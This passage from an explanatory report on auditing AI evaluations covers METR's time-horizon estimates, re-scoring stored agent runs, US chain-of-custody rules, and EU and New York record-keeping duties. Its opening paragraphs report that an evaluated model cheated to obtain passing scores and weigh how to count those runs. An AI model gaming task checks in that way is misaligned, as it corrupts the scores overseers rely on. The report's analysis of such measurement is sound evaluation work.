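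Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed the task within the rules, while counting it as success measures how often the model got a passing score by any means. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the remaining runs show what the model would have done without cheating. It also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of almost six years of full-time work.

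METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. The runs do support the weaker claim that the model's time horizon is longer than four hours, because both published intervals lie entirely above that, but they don't show that it is longer than a day. The four-hour claim still relies on METR having found most of the cheating, because any missed cases count as successes.

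The report on the evaluation should also list what remains unknown. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review changed no conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When changing failures to successes lowers the result

The simple method for finding worst-case bounds also fails for METR's time horizon. Changing a failure to a success always raises a success rate, so its two extremes are easy to find, but the same change can lower a time horizon. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the stored results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

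The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed the 50% line at longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and crossed the line earlier. An analyst who marks all the unverified runs as failures, then all as successes, may therefore miss the highest and lowest possible horizons. Recalculating the horizon for many combinations of outcomes, including successes on short tasks with failures on long ones, is safer.

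### What METR could recalculate without new runs

Stored runs also let analysts correct old results. Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve-fitting software penalized steep slopes, which METR later identified as a mistake. Removing the penalty's effect lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. METR describes no new runs for this correction, and none should have been necessary, because it only had to refit the curves to task lengths and success rates it already had.

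In the same post, METR tried other changes that needed only the stored results. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Capping every task's length at 8 hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%, and fitting other reasonable curves lowered them by up to 35%. Most of these results stayed within the original confidence intervals, which were very wide. Outsiders can do similar work because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page with dated updates, links to the raw data and analysis code.

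An earlier revision, in January, required access to the models because METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and stored runs can't show how a model would do on a task it never attempted. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, while others needed major changes to the agent software or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The January revision changed the estimates more than the March correction would. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

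An analyst can use an archive's 1,000 agent runs to test another scorer, another rule for what counts as cheating, or another statistical model. Running a new task requires a working copy of the right checkpoint.

### How US courts treat a gap in custody

American courts regularly deal with evidence whose history is incomplete, and they separate its admissibility from its weight. A judge first decides whether the jury may see an item, and the jury then decides how much to believe it. Technical reports tend to merge these two questions.

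To authenticate an item, Rule 901(a) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011) requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party offering it claims. The standard is low, and the evidence needed depends on the claim. An auditor can easily show that a disk contains the files received on 7 October 2026, but needs more evidence to show that they are the developer's original logs from 2024. The first claim may be no use in a case about what the developer knew in 2024.

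Rule 902(14), as printed in the law journal Judicature, covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file and authenticated by a process of digital identification, which in practice usually means comparing hashes. A qualified person can certify the match in writing, so the party doesn't need a separate witness just to authenticate the copy. The manifest the analyst made on receiving the archive would suit this rule well. It would show that the working copy matches what arrived, but not what the files contained in 2024.

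Gaps in the chain of custody normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated this statement from an appeals court in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a case about laboratory certificates in a cocaine trial. The prosecution has to establish the chain of custody, but it decides which steps are important enough to need evidence and doesn't have to call everyone who handled the item. The main ruling was that prosecutors couldn't present the analysts' conclusions through sworn certificates instead of live testimony, so an auditor whose written report accuses someone of a crime might well have to appear in person.

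The word "normally" allows for exclusion when a gap is so serious that no reasonable jury could find that the item is what the party claims. If the only evidence that a directory contains the developer's checkpoint is its name, "step_40000", a judge could reasonably exclude the directory. A lineage test linking its contents to the developer's published model would probably be enough to get it before the jury, though the jury could still doubt the step number.

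Admitting a log as evidence therefore does little to show that its results are right. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, says the threshold for authenticity is significantly lower than the one for reliability. Even after someone certifies that a computer produced a record, the other side can still object that the record is unreliable.

The committee has drafted two rules for AI evidence. Draft Rule 707 would apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert witness and that output would be expert testimony if a person gave it. This could include a language model's verdicts on 1,000 agent transcripts. The party would have to show that the method was reliable and reliably applied. The committee's draft note suggests looking at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the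 output.

Draft Rule 901(c) would set a two-step test for evidence that may have been fabricated by generative AI. A party that calls an item fake would first need enough evidence to support a finding that AI fabricated it. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The rule's definition includes text, so it could cover a transcript invented by a language model, but apparently not one that a person had edited by hand. Analysts could borrow the first step by treating the fact that anyone could have edited a log as a reason to check it, but not as evidence that someone did.

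Neither draft is in force. The committee decided in May 2026 to consult technical experts first. It had found few cases in which courts had to deal with deepfakes. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it also declined in June to act on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving toward shelving the project.

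### Which test records developers have to keep

Worst-case bounds get wider with every record that disappears, so it matters what developers must keep. The EU AI Act sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Once those duties take effect, a provider's technical documentation must include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider must also keep the logs that the system generates automatically in use, but the minimum for these is six months. An investigation that starts a year after an incident could find that the provider had lawfully deleted them.

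For general-purpose models, such as the large language models in most of this report's examples, the act requires documentation of the testing process and the evaluation results. A summary could meet this requirement without including the raw outputs an analyst needs for re-scoring.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models goes further on storage. Under its transparency chapter, signatories agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release. They also agree to control the documentation's quality and integrity and protect it from unintended alterations, but the code doesn't prescribe digests, signatures or a copy held by someone else. "Unintended" also seems a poor fit for an outside investigator's main worry, that the developer changed its own records on purpose.

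New York's legislature took another approach in the RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models. The version it passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep information on specific tests and their results for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. This information would have needed enough detail for an outsider to repeat the testing procedure, including the temperatures, token limits and prompts whose absence often prevents a re-run. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, so developers' duties depend on the amended text.

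### Commitments to keep old weights

Even a complete log covers only the tasks the model attempted, so answering new questions requires the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

This would make it possible to repeat an old test on a released model long after customers lose access to it. It doesn't guarantee that outsiders can run the model, so it alone wouldn't have helped METR with the models it could no longer access in January. It also doesn't cover every intermediate checkpoint, and a developer might delete a file like "step_40000" to save space.

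A faithful re-run would also need the companion files and the original software, so the developer should preserve those too and publish a digest of the whole set on the day of release.
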